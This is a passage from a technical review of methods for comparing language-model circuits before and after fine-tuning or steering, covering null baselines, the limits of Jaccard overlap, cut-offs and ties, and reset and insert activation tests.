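The middle column shows that Pythia-1.4B's circuits for common and rare words are largely different, but two circuits for equally common words differ almost as much. The gap between the two columns is statistically significant in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but the effect is tiny compared with the noise.

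The remaining gap could reflect a real difference in how the model copies rare words. To test this, the experimenters started from the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured how much this improved accuracy on each band. The improvement on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the edges' own band, whereas specialised edges should mostly help their own. Only 1% to 2% of these edges appeared in all three samples from their band, so most of them seem to be products of the extraction rather than lasting differences between bands.

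Each circuit also did about as well on test prompts from another sample of the same band as on its own, reaching 99.0% to 101.7% of its original accuracy. Yet in Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions.

Whole circuits for rarer words transferred better to common words than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4B, they achieved 92.1% accuracy on common words, whereas circuits for common words achieved 71.7% on rarer ones. This is probably because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. The asymmetry mostly reversed on a second task, subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. On that task, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and in Pythia-410M they overlapped more (0.69 versus 0.63).

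Finding no specialisation is informative only if the test could have detected it. The experimenters therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue word told the model to copy from the prompt and another told it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of these models, switching off attention heads in the later layers impaired only the copying, and switching off MLPs there impaired only the memorised answers. With the same extraction method, the average Jaccard index was 0.789 between repeated extractions under the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, compared with 0.141 expected by chance for circuits of these sizes. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other.

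The method can therefore detect a change of mechanism when the two mechanisms use different parts of the network. Fine-tuning or steering will often have a subtler effect, and this control does not show how small a change the method can detect.

### Choosing the unit of comparison

The size of the baseline also depends on whether a circuit consists of whole components or something smaller. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of nodes. They then formed a task circuit S from the nodes selected in at least half of the examples. If C is the circuit for a single example, then

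reuse = average of |S ∩ C| / |C| over all examples

This measures how consistent the circuit is across examples. A separate test of whether the circuit is specific to the task compared the accuracy lost from switching off the task's own circuit with the accuracy lost from switching off the circuits of the other five tasks. These are the results with EAP-IG.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
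|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from switching off the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent across examples, but switching off another task's circuit damages performance almost as much as switching off the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but most of the neurons selected for one example don't matter for most others. Li and Subramani tested features from sparse autoencoders only in Gemma 2 2B, where the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

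Component circuits for different tasks overlap so much that they are not specific to a task. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task. So changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks, which made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and 10% of its nodes is about 23. If two circuits each contained 23 of the 26 blocks, they would share at least 20, giving a Jaccard index of at least 0.77 whatever the two tasks were. High overlap between a circuit's components before and after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model still performs the task the same way.

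The set of neurons in a task circuit could be quite reproducible even though reuse is low. Reuse compares single examples with the task circuit, while a null baseline compares two task circuits, each based on many examples. With 1,000 examples, the estimated share of examples in which a neuron appears has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so a neuron that appears in 60% of cases will almost always pass the 50% threshold again. The set would still leave out most of what the model does on any one example.

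Stability alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a unit. The gap between the overlap for repeated extractions and the overlap for unrelated tasks matters more, because a measurable change has to fall within it. In an invented example, component circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.90 when extracted twice and 0.80 for unrelated tasks, while edge circuits have 0.60 and 0.10. The edge circuits are noisier, but they leave a range of 0.50 in which to detect a change, compared with 0.10 for the component circuits. Researchers could measure both overlaps in a pilot study on the original model before comparing that model with the modified one.

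### How much of a change is noise?

A study of an intervention can calculate its own baseline as follows:

1. Draw several separate samples of prompts for the original model and several for the modified one.
2. Extract a circuit from each sample, with the same settings and the same number of edges.
3. Calculate the average Jaccard index for pairs of circuits from the same version of the model. Call this W (within).
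4. Calculate the average for pairs with one circuit from each version. Call this B (between).
5. Compare B with W.

Suppose each circuit has 100 edges, W is 0.60 and B is 0.55. (These numbers are invented.) Without the baseline, an overlap of 0.55 might suggest that the intervention had replaced a large part of the circuit. But the share of the difference that also appears without any intervention is

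(1 − W) / (1 − B) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89

Two circuits of 100 edges each share 75 edges if their Jaccard index is 0.60, and about 71 if it is 0.55. So the circuits before and after the intervention differ in about 29 edges, and about 25 of these would have differed without the intervention. The intervention accounts for at most the other four. We can't tell from this calculation which four they are, so a list of edges that the intervention "added" would be mostly noise.

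Even the gap of 0.05 could be due to chance. To check, researchers can pool all the circuits, split them at random into two equal groups, and see how often W − B is at least as large as in the real data. With three circuits from each version, there are ten ways to split them, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1. Five circuits from each allow 126 splits and a p-value as low as 0.008. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also recommends at least five extractions for models with a billion parameters or more.

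W should be measured on both versions, because an intervention could make the circuit noisier without changing its core. Instruction tuning hardly affected stability in the Llama models that Méloux and colleagues tested. But Li and Subramani found that node reuse in OLMo-2-1B was highest early in pretraining and declined afterwards, so training can change how consistent a circuit is.

This baseline assumes that the two versions use different samples of prompts. Many studies use the same prompts for both, which is sensible because some of the sampling noise then cancels out. A baseline from separate samples would overstate the noise in these studies and could hide a real effect. Extracting the circuit twice from the original model on identical prompts doesn't provide a useful baseline either, because a method without randomness would give exactly the same circuit.

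A placebo intervention gives a better baseline for studies that reuse prompts. For steering, this could be a random vector of the same length at the same layer. For fine-tuning, it could be training of the same length on unrelated data, similar to how Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a placebo model on correct medical advice. If the placebo moves as many edges across the cut-off as the real intervention, the change in the circuit isn't specific to the intervention. Fine-tuning also varies from run to run, so researchers would ideally repeat the training with several random seeds, as well as repeating the extraction.

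### Can the noise be reduced?

The simplest remedy is to use more prompts, which reduces sampling error but not the disagreement between scoring methods. Another is to extract the circuit several times and keep only the edges that appear in most extractions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised circuit accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models.

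Finding the 75 circuits for such a vote took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten GPU-hours each, although gradient-based methods are much faster. The vote also removes edges close to the cut-off, where an intervention might have its effect. The combined circuit still needs its own baseline, which means repeating the whole procedure, including the vote.

Méloux and colleagues suggest accounting for variability when selecting edges, for instance by penalising those whose scores differ greatly between prompts. They also suggest reporting a probability for each edge instead of a single circuit. Researchers comparing circuits before and after an intervention could then report, for example, that an edge appeared in 30% of extractions before and 80% after, which is more informative than listing it as "added".

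*Beyond Patching* tries to avoid one source of variation, the choice of corrupted prompts. Its method, spectral circuit analysis, starts from paraphrases of the same prompt and from the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. For each of 100 prompts, average the gradients over five paraphrases. What the paraphrases have in common should remain, while the effects of the wording partly cancel. If these effects were independent, averaging five paraphrases would reduce them to about 45% of their original size.
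2. In each layer, collect the averaged gradients for the attention heads and, separately, for the MLP matrices.
3. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies, and keep the directions that account for 95% of the total squared size of the gradients.
4. Score each head or matrix by multiplying two numbers. One measures how closely the gradients in its group agree in direction across prompts, and the other how much that head or matrix contributes to the main directions.

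The paper tests this on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It judges a ranking of attention heads by how quickly patching the top heads removes the behaviour. By this measure, its rankings were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. On the Mary and John task, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and EAP-IG did equally well.

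These results show that the method finds important heads without corrupted prompts, but they don't measure how much the ranking changes when the extraction is repeated, which a null baseline requires. The benefit of averaging also depends on the task. The gradients of paraphrases differed from one another 13% as much as those of different prompts in one version of subject–verb agreement, but 81% as much in a task about the colours of objects. The method also requires choosing paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts, and the paper lists this choice as needing more study.

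Another drawback of the method is that it scores only whole attention heads and MLP matrices (168 in total in GPT-2 small), not the connections between them. Even if its rankings turned out to be very stable, they could not show whether an intervention had rewired connections between the same components.

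## What does overlap between two circuits fail to show?

Overlap can mislead even when repeated extractions agree and sampling noise is small, because it measures how many edges two circuits share without testing what those edges do. Hanna and colleagues concluded that "measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness" after comparing two circuit-finding methods, EAP and EAP-IG, in GPT-2 small. Researchers at the time often judged such methods by how many components their circuits shared with circuits from real patching experiments. Both methods did well on this test, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on several tasks.

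Two circuits can share almost all their edges and still differ greatly in faithfulness. Suppose a circuit for the Mary and John task has 100 edges, and only one of them carries the information about which name appears twice. A second circuit contains the other 99 edges, which still connect the prompt to the output. The Jaccard index is 0.99, but the second circuit can't distinguish the two names, so its faithfulness may be close to zero.

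### Equal overlap, unequal losses

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao measured both overlap and faithfulness for the same pairs of circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, extracted a circuit for each variant from the top 5% of edges, and tested whether it also worked on other variants of the same task. If C_i is the circuit for variant i and D_j the test prompts for variant j, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

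loss(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f is faithfulness. The transfer counts as a failure if the loss is larger than the noise in f, which the researchers estimated by resampling the test prompts.

One of the tasks lists eight objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for questions about the third and eighth objects had a Jaccard index of 0.46, so each shared about 63% of its edges with the other. On questions about the eighth object, the third-object circuit recovered only 39% of the model's effect, 53.8 percentage points less than the eighth-object circuit. On questions about the third object, the eighth-object circuit recovered only 12.1 points less than the third-object circuit.

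The table shows all seven pairs of variants for which the transfer failed in both directions. The pairs with names and letters come from the Mary and John task, where the letter variant uses labels such as "Person X".

| Model | Variants A and B | Jaccard index | Loss, A's circuit on B (points) | Loss, B's circuit on A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fourth object, eighth object | 0.48 | 30.1 | 5.9 |
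| Llama 3.1 8B | Three names, extra sentence | 0.47 | 6.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Third object, eighth object | 0.46 | 53.8 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First object, eighth object | 0.45 | 39.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Names, letters | 0.39 | 7.8 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Names, letters | 0.38 | 14.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-2 small | Names, letters | 0.30 | 27.0 | 12.7 |

The four pairs with a Jaccard index between 0.45 and 0.48 have losses from 5.9 to 53.8 points. The largest loss for the pair with the lowest overlap is 27.0 points, about half that for the third and eighth objects.

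Some of the smaller losses are less serious than they look. On questions about the third object, that variant's own circuit scored 108% of the full model's effect, while the eighth-object circuit scored 96%. The eighth-object circuit was closer to the full model, but its transfer counts as a failure under the rule.

Of the 136 pairs tested, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for two-way pairs and 0.55 for one-way pairs, so overlap did not distinguish these two groups. Rai and colleagues suggest that in a one-way transfer, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap.

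The Jaccard index is the same whichever circuit comes first, so no refinement of it would reveal the direction. The transfer test does reveal it, and researchers can adapt that test to interventions by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the model. They would run the original model's circuit in the modified model, and vice versa. Prakash and colleagues did the first of these tests, running Llama-7B's circuit in fine-tuned versions of the model.

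### Cut-offs and ties

Overlap also depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. Pandere and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models at five cut-offs, using the same edge scores each time. The table shows the Jaccard index.

| Model | Top 10 edges | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
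| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Measured overlap depends on how many edges are compared. With the top 10 edges, all three models have high overlap by the researchers' threshold of 0.6, and instruction tuning seems to have preserved each model's circuit. None of the models has high overlap with the top 1,000 edges. The paper describes the overlap there as low, although the values are above its own threshold of 0.3 for low overlap. The order of the models also changes with the number of edges, since Qwen has more overlap than Gemma at 20 edges and less at 50.

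The researchers based their verdicts on the top 50 and recommend fixing the cut-off in advance. This prevents anyone from choosing the cut-off that gives the answer they want, but a different cut-off chosen in advance would still have given a different verdict.

A better measure can largely solve this problem. Researchers can report the overlap at many cut-offs, as this table does, or use the smallest circuit that reaches a given faithfulness in each model. Measures of the whole ranking avoid a sharp cut-off, but they may disagree because they weight the edges differently. Rank-biased overlap, which emphasises the top of the list, was 0.83 for Llama and Gemma but 0.53 for Qwen, so Qwen's strongest edges changed most. Kendall's correlation, which weights every pair of edges equally, was slightly higher for Qwen (0.70) than for the other two (0.66 and 0.67), so the overall order of Qwen's edges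 changed slightly less.

Ties can have an even larger effect than cut-offs. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters on short logic proofs in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. A typical problem supplies proofs of p and q, and the goal is to prove "(p and q) or r". The model must write the next proof step, which is to choose the left side of the "or" and combine the two proofs.

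The researchers compared an ordinary ("dense") model with one with 75% of its weights held at zero. After reinforcement learning, both kinds of model solved more than 93% of test problems. In each model, they ranked the 1,024 attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them and took the top ten. On problems that both models solved, the two lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666.

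However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke these ties by head number in both models, so it tended to pick the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the Jaccard index fell to about 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same.

The low value is no more trustworthy than the high one. Suppose the same 200 heads tied for first place in both models, and the software drew ten of them at random each time. The two lists would have an average of 0.5 heads in common. That gives a Jaccard index of about 0.03, even though the tied groups are identical. Random tie-breaking therefore shows that a list of ten heads is meaningless here, but it doesn't show that the two models use different heads.

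To find out whether two models' most important heads have different positions in the network, researchers need scores without ties. In another pair of dense and sparse models, Sheng and Fu switched off each head in turn and measured how much worse the model did on nine kinds of proof. The two models' lists of their ten most important heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.00585, which corresponds to one shared head in one of the nine tasks. These scores were enough to show that the most important heads did have different positions.

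### Sign and strength

Overlap ignores the sign and strength of each edge's score, so it can count an edge as shared even if that edge supported the false claim in the prompt before tuning and opposed it afterwards. Most of the strongest edges kept their sign after tuning. Among the edges in the top 50 for either the base or the tuned model, 1 of 62 changed sign in Llama, 5 of 65 in Gemma and 7 of 72 in Qwen.

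Ignoring the signs of the scores also made the rankings of attention heads look more similar. When Pandere and colleagues used absolute scores, the Spearman correlation between each base model and its tuned version was between 0.82 and 0.91. With signed scores, it was 0.84 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen.

This failure is the easiest to fix because methods such as EAP-IG already calculate a signed score for every edge, and researchers can publish and compare those scores.

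### What counts as the same part?

Two models can share most of their components at one level of detail and almost none at another. Sheng and Fu compared their dense and sparse models at three levels. For whole heads, the Jaccard index was 0.666, though that figure depended on ties. They then grouped connections by layer, by the types of component they connect and by the proof rules for which the circuit uses them. The ten strongest groups had an average Jaccard index of 0.163. When they compared individual weights in the second pair of models, the two models' top-ten lists shared no weights.

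Whether an overlap of 0.163 is more than chance depends on the baseline. When the researchers drew ten groups at random, with equal probability, from those that had appeared in any top-ten list, the average overlap was 0.126, and the observed overlap was slightly higher than chance would explain (p = 0.04). When they gave higher-scoring groups a greater chance of being drawn, the average rose to 0.155 and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.32). The dense model overlapped more with the models that had 25%, 50% or 90% of their weights at zero, exceeding the score-weighted baseline by between 0.06 and 0.14.

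Grouping can also make overlap high by chance, because it can leave few groups to choose from. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same sparse model, the top ten groups had a Jaccard index of about 0.8, but random choices from the model's candidate groups gave 0.75 to 0.77. The 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that the extraction is repeatable. Rank-biased overlap was more informative, at 0.86 to 0.88 across the dense and sparse models, compared with about 0.4 for random rankings.

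Low overlap between two separately trained models is unsurprising, because the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training and there is no particular reason to expect head 5 to do the same job in both. Matching heads by number makes much more sense for fine-tuning and steering, since a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and a steered model keeps them. The results from the proof models therefore show how a comparison can go wrong, but not how much overlap to expect after fine-tuning.

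In one example, the dense and sparse models used the same general method on a proof problem, but with different components. In both, attention heads near the end of the problem selected and copied the relevant information, and later MLPs used it to favour the right proof step. The circuits therefore match in their general method, but not in which heads someone would need to switch off.

These two answers address different questions, so a better measure can't decide between them. Researchers can only say which level of detail matters for their purpose and compare the circuits at that level. If a developer has built a steering method around five heads of a base model, the overlap of heads in the tuned version is relevant. To find out whether the model still does the task in the same way, researchers need to test what the components do, because overlap at any level is only indirect evidence.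 The same components could also carry different information, as the Eiffel Tower edit showed.

Results can depend on the kind of circuit as well as the size of its parts. Sheng and Fu used several definitions of a circuit to compare models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. In their compact circuits, which keep just enough components to preserve the model's answers, the models trained on a gradual curriculum had the smallest circuits. In graphs chosen to keep the model's loss below a very strict limit, the same models had the largest, though fewer than a third of these graphs met the limit. Other choices made little difference. With a looser limit, treating a head's query and key as one node or as two changed the average share of nodes in the circuit by at most 2.4 percentage points.

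### Several circuits for one behaviour

All these comparisons depend on the assumption that there is a single circuit to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this the functional anisotropy hypothesis, meaning that each behaviour comes from one mechanism, or nearly one, with a special place in the model's structure. The paper presents two "sheaves", which are like circuits but also select individual weights, for the Mary and John task. Both achieve perfect accuracy, although they overlap by only 4.1%.

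The search penalised overlap, so it was looking for different solutions. The result shows that such pairs exist, but not that an ordinary method would find completely different circuits from one run to the next. It also doesn't show whether the model normally uses both. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, and it could produce a combination that works on its own but contributes little when the whole network is running. Switching off each sheaf in the full model would help show whether the model uses it, unless the two are redundant.

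A simple invented example shows how this could affect a comparison before and after fine-tuning. Suppose two routes, A and B, each contribute 1 to the right answer, and the output cannot exceed 1:

output = min(A + B, 1)

Routes A and B are each a perfectly faithful circuit alone. A researcher looking for the smallest faithful circuit, starting with the strongest route, might report A in the original model. If fine-tuning raises B's strength to 1.1, the same procedure reports B. The Jaccard index between the two reported circuits is zero, even though the output is the same and both routes still work.

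In this situation, the question "Which circuit does the model use?" has no unique answer, and more prompts or a better overlap measure would not provide one. But researchers can still test whether the original circuit works in the modified model. Route A has a faithfulness of 1 in both versions, so fine-tuning has not removed it. The same test shows that fine-tuning did not create route B. To describe the change fully, researchers would also need to measure the strength of each route.

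One circuit can also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to extract a circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about boxes. They compared it with circuits of the same size for each task alone.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
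| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both, and nothing in its faithfulness reveals that it combines two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for additions and 55% only in the one for boxes. (With plain EAP, the mixed circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.08 on boxes, so this doesn't happen with every method.)

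Low overlap also need not mean lower faithfulness. The mixed circuit shares 43% of its edges with the circuit for additions, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.27. Pandere and colleagues would count this as low overlap, yet both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.92 on additions. Evidently, more than half of the edges in the additions circuit can be replaced with edges for another task without measurably reducing faithfulness on additions.

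Mixed circuits make changes hard to interpret. If fine-tuning changed only how the model adds, a circuit from mixed prompts would change partially, as if one mechanism had been modified slightly. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the prompts by their edge scores before extracting circuits. In the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in both directions, grouping mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, it did not consistently separate the circuits better than random grouping did. Grouping can therefore help when the mechanisms are very different, but subtler mixtures may go unnoticed.

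### What a comparison should report

Sheng and Fu recommend that any study of extracted circuits should state:

- which kind of circuit it reports
- the rule for extracting it and the threshold for keeping components
- how it scores components and breaks ties
- the random baseline
- whether queries and keys are separate nodes
- the level of detail at which it compares circuits
- any control experiments that limit the interpretation.

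With these details, readers could see, for example, that an overlap of 0.666 depends on how tied heads are numbered. They still couldn't tell whether the circuit from one model works in another, so a study of steering or fine-tuning should also report each circuit's faithfulness in both versions of the model.

### Why topology is still useful

Despite these limits, comparing topology is a practical way to choose which edges to test. The larger models that Rai and colleagues studied have roughly a million edges, too many to patch one by one. Researchers can score them all with EAP-IG and then experiment on the edges that entered or left the circuit.

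There is some evidence that such a search finds components that matter. For each of nine tasks in the proof models, Sheng and Fu selected the ten heads with the most connections and checked whether they were among the 100 heads that mattered most when switched off. In the dense model 31 of the 90 selections were, and in the sparse model 46 were, compared with about 9 expected from random choices. The selected heads were concentrated in certain layers, so random heads from the same layers might have done better than 9. The CircuitLoRA experiment also supports using topology this way, because adding training capacity to the layers whose edges changed most worked better than adding it to random layers.

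Overlap can also be informative within one model and one task. In Qwen, circuits for questions about neighbouring objects had a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, which fell steadily to 0.41 for the first and eighth objects. Transfer between the circuits weakened over the same range. The researchers kept the model, method and circuit size the same, which is also possible when comparing a model before and after an intervention.

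Before comparing two circuits, researchers should check that each explains the model it came from. Rai and colleagues tested each circuit on its own task variant. Of the 59 circuits found with plain EAP, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3, and four were no better than an empty circuit. Overlap between two such circuits is not useful evidence about the model. All 69 circuits found with EAP-IG scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90.

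Comparing which edges two circuits share is more useful for finding possible changes than for ruling them out. If the overlap is clearly lower than between repeated extractions from the same model, researchers can patch the edges that differ and test each circuit in the other version of the model. If the overlap is high, they still need to compare the signs and strengths of the shared edges.

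## Does a larger circuit change go with a larger change in behaviour?

A large change to a circuit can leave all of a model's answers the same, and a small one can flip many answers if the logits for the competing answers were nearly equal. In an invented example, a model's logit for "yes" is 0.1 higher than its logit for "no" on every prompt in one set, and 5 higher on every prompt in another. Lowering the "yes" logit by 0.2 changes every answer in the first set, but lowering it by 3 changes none in the second.

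Plotting circuit change against behavioural change at several steering strengths would not settle the question either, because stronger steering tends to increase both, along with many other differences inside the model. The two could therefore rise together even if the measured edges had no effect on the answers.

### The four combinations

The table gives possible explanations for each combination of circuit change and behavioural change.

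| | Behaviour changes little | Behaviour changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit changes little | The intervention did little, or it affected prompts or behaviours that nobody tested | A few edges matter greatly, the same edges carry different information, or the cause lies outside the measured circuit |
| Circuit changes a lot | New edges do the same job as the old ones, other components compensate, or the extraction is noisy | The circuit change causes the new behaviour, or the intervention causes both separately |

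The bottom right cell, where the circuit and the behaviour both change a lot, is the easiest to misread. Suppose that fine-tuning makes a model friendlier and less accurate. The circuit for answering factual questions might change because the answers now begin with a friendly phrase, while the errors come from a few edges that the researchers overlooked. Both changes would come from the same training, but the measured edges would not explain the errors.

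Overlap can also stay the same while the behavioural change varies, as it did for Llama in the knowledge-conflict experiments. To find out which explanation is right, researchers need to intervene on the components that changed.

### Reset and insert tests

Both tests swap activations between the original model and the changed one while the two process the same text.

1. In the reset test, researchers run the changed model but give the selected components the activations they have in the original. If the behaviour moves back towards its original level, the changed model needs these changes.
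2. In the insert test, they run the original model but give the selected components the activations they have in the changed one. If the behaviour moves towards its new level, these changes are enough to produce at least part of the effect.

The researchers have to repeat the swap at every new token to test a whole written answer. The attention-freezing experiments on refusal were reset tests of this kind. The swap test between refusal vectors also checked whether a chosen set of edges was enough.

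Suppose an intervention raises the rate of some behaviour from 20% to 70%. Resetting the selected components lowers it to 40%, and inserting their changed activations into the original model raises it to 35%. The shares of the change are

share removed by resetting = (70 − 40) / (70 − 20) = 60%

share reproduced by inserting = (35 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 30%

These figures need controls, because disturbing any large group of components may affect the behaviour. The table continues the invented example.

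| Test | Rate of the behaviour | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the selected components | 40% | 60% removed |
| Reset equally many random components | 65% | 10% removed |
| Insert the selected components' changed activations | 35% | 30% reproduced |
| Insert the changed activations of equally many random components | 22% | 4% reproduced |
| Add random vectors of equal size to the selected components | 24% | 8% reproduced |

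Researchers should draw many sets of random components, from the same layers and of the same type as the selected ones, to see how much the results vary. The random vectors disturb the selected components by the same amount as the insert test does, but in an arbitrary direction. In this example they raise the rate by 4 points, so up to 4 of the 15 points from the insert test could come from disturbing the components rather than from the specific change inserted. The reset test needs the same control, with random vectors of the same length as the differences that resetting removes.

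If the effects of the selected components and of everything else simply added together, both tests would give the same share. A group responsible for 60% of the change would score 60% on both, so the two shares need not add up to 100%. Here the shares differ because the two groups of changes interact. Resetting the selected components leaves only the other changes, which keep the rate 20 points above its original level. The selected changes alone raise it by 15 points. Both groups together raise it by 50 points, 15 more than the sum of their separate effects.

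The shares differ most when the behaviour needs both groups, or when either group alone is enough. In each case, one test gives 100% and the other gives zero, as with necessity and sufficiency tests on a pair of attention heads.

The split between the groups is approximate, because the activations that researchers insert reflect changes in earlier components. Fine-tuning may also change the weights in later layers, so a low share from the insert test could mean either that the selected components matter little or that they depend on those later changes.

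### Editing a value with a known effect

These tests are easier to interpret if researchers know in advance what an internal change should do. In one such case, from *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One part of the state is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the model's representation of this bit at layer 12 but left the written token unchanged. If the model uses this representation to track the state, it should apply the next move to the edited bit.

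The researchers used two versions of the task with different rules for updating the bit. The model's next state followed the edited bit in 80% of cases under the first rules and 91% under the second, compared with about 2% for edits using random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction usually changed to match, so the edit did not just favour one answer.

Shih and colleagues traced the route from the edited bit to the prediction by blocking attention from one token position to another in a single layer. They measured the edit's effect as the share of predictions that followed the edited state minus the share that followed the original one. Under the first rules, blocking one connection in layer 22 reduced the effect by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035. Blocking a similar connection from a different part of the state hardly changed the effect. A large change in behaviour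 can therefore depend almost entirely on one connection, which would add very little to a count of changed edges.

Under the second rules, the same connection accounted for only about a quarter of the effect. A set of four connections together accounted for 69%. The table shows, on the same scale, how much of the effect disappeared when the researchers blocked each connection alone and when they blocked it in addition to the other three.

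| Connection | Blocked alone | Blocked after the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, from the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, from the bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, from the bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |

Blocking all four connections together removed 0.532, more than the 0.472 total from blocking each one separately. A ranking based on blocking single connections would put the layer 23 connection last, but it matters a great deal once the others are blocked. It probably carries information that the other connections also carry.

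A control using the same number of connections also supports this route. Shih and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of four from 32 candidate connections. The median loss across these sets was 0.055, and the chosen set did more damage than 99.6% of them. A few random sets did more damage than the chosen one, so the route is important but not necessarily the best possible set of four.

### Bridge components in the proof models

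The proof models from *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* provide some evidence that circuit structure and performance go together. In these experiments, Sheng and Fu compared simple proofs, which use a single rule, with combined proofs, which use several. They call a component a bridge component if it belongs to the circuit for a combined proof but to none of the circuits for the simple proofs that make it up. If C is the combined circuit and A₁ and A₂ are the simple ones,

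bridge fraction = |C \ (A₁ ∪ A₂)| / |C|

The researchers trained models on two ranges of text formats. For each range, they started reinforcement learning from three kinds of checkpoint: one trained on a curriculum from simple to combined proofs, one trained only on combined proofs, and one trained only on simple proofs. Reinforcement learning always used combined proofs. Each row is an average over five levels of sparsity and three random seeds.

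| Formats | Earlier training | Gain on combined proofs (points) | Bridge fraction | Circuit's share of all components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate range | Curriculum | 24.6 | 0.343 | 0.514 |
| Moderate range | Combined only | 14.2 | 0.021 | 0.721 |
| Moderate range | Simple only | at most 4.3 | 0.054 | 0.773 |
| Wide range | Curriculum | 31.3 | 0.161 | 0.674 |
| Wide range | Combined only | 18.1 | 0.028 | 0.710 |
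| Wide range | Simple only | at most 5.6 | 0.023 | 0.776 |

The two curriculum conditions have the largest gains and the largest bridge fractions, but Sheng and Fu warn that the association rests on these two conditions alone. Of the two, the one with the larger bridge fraction has the smaller gain. The other four rows show no clear relationship either. The models trained only on combined proofs gained much more than those trained only on simple ones, but their bridge fractions were no larger overall.

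Circuit size may explain part of the pattern. When each circuit contains three quarters of a model's components, two simple circuits together include nearly all of them, leaving few for a bridge. If the simple circuits are as large as the combined one and each contains a random fraction f of all components, the expected bridge fraction is (1 − f)². This rough estimate, based on size alone, is highest for the two curriculum conditions, at 0.24 and 0.11, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the rest.

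The bridge fraction compares circuits for different tasks in one model after training, so it also isn't a circuit change in the sense used so far. A bridge component could have existed before reinforcement learning began.

To test directly whether bridge components matter, the researchers replaced these components' activations with averages. In one model with 75% of its weights at zero, this lowered accuracy on all five kinds of combined proof, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. As a control, they compared subsets of bridge components with equally large sets of other components of the same type, from the same layers and with similar importance scores. The table shows accuracy on the combined proofs, with ranges over three random draws.

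| Goal of the proof | No replacement | All bridge components | Bridge subset | Matched other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.965–0.970 | 0.010–0.085 |
| (p or q) and r | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.940–0.945 | 0.000–0.010 |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 0.990 | 0.460 | 0.790–0.855 | 0.000 |
| (p and q) and r | 0.995 | 0.405 | 0.805–0.860 | 0.000 |
| (p or q) or r | 0.975 | 0.295 | 0.840–0.920 | 0.000 |

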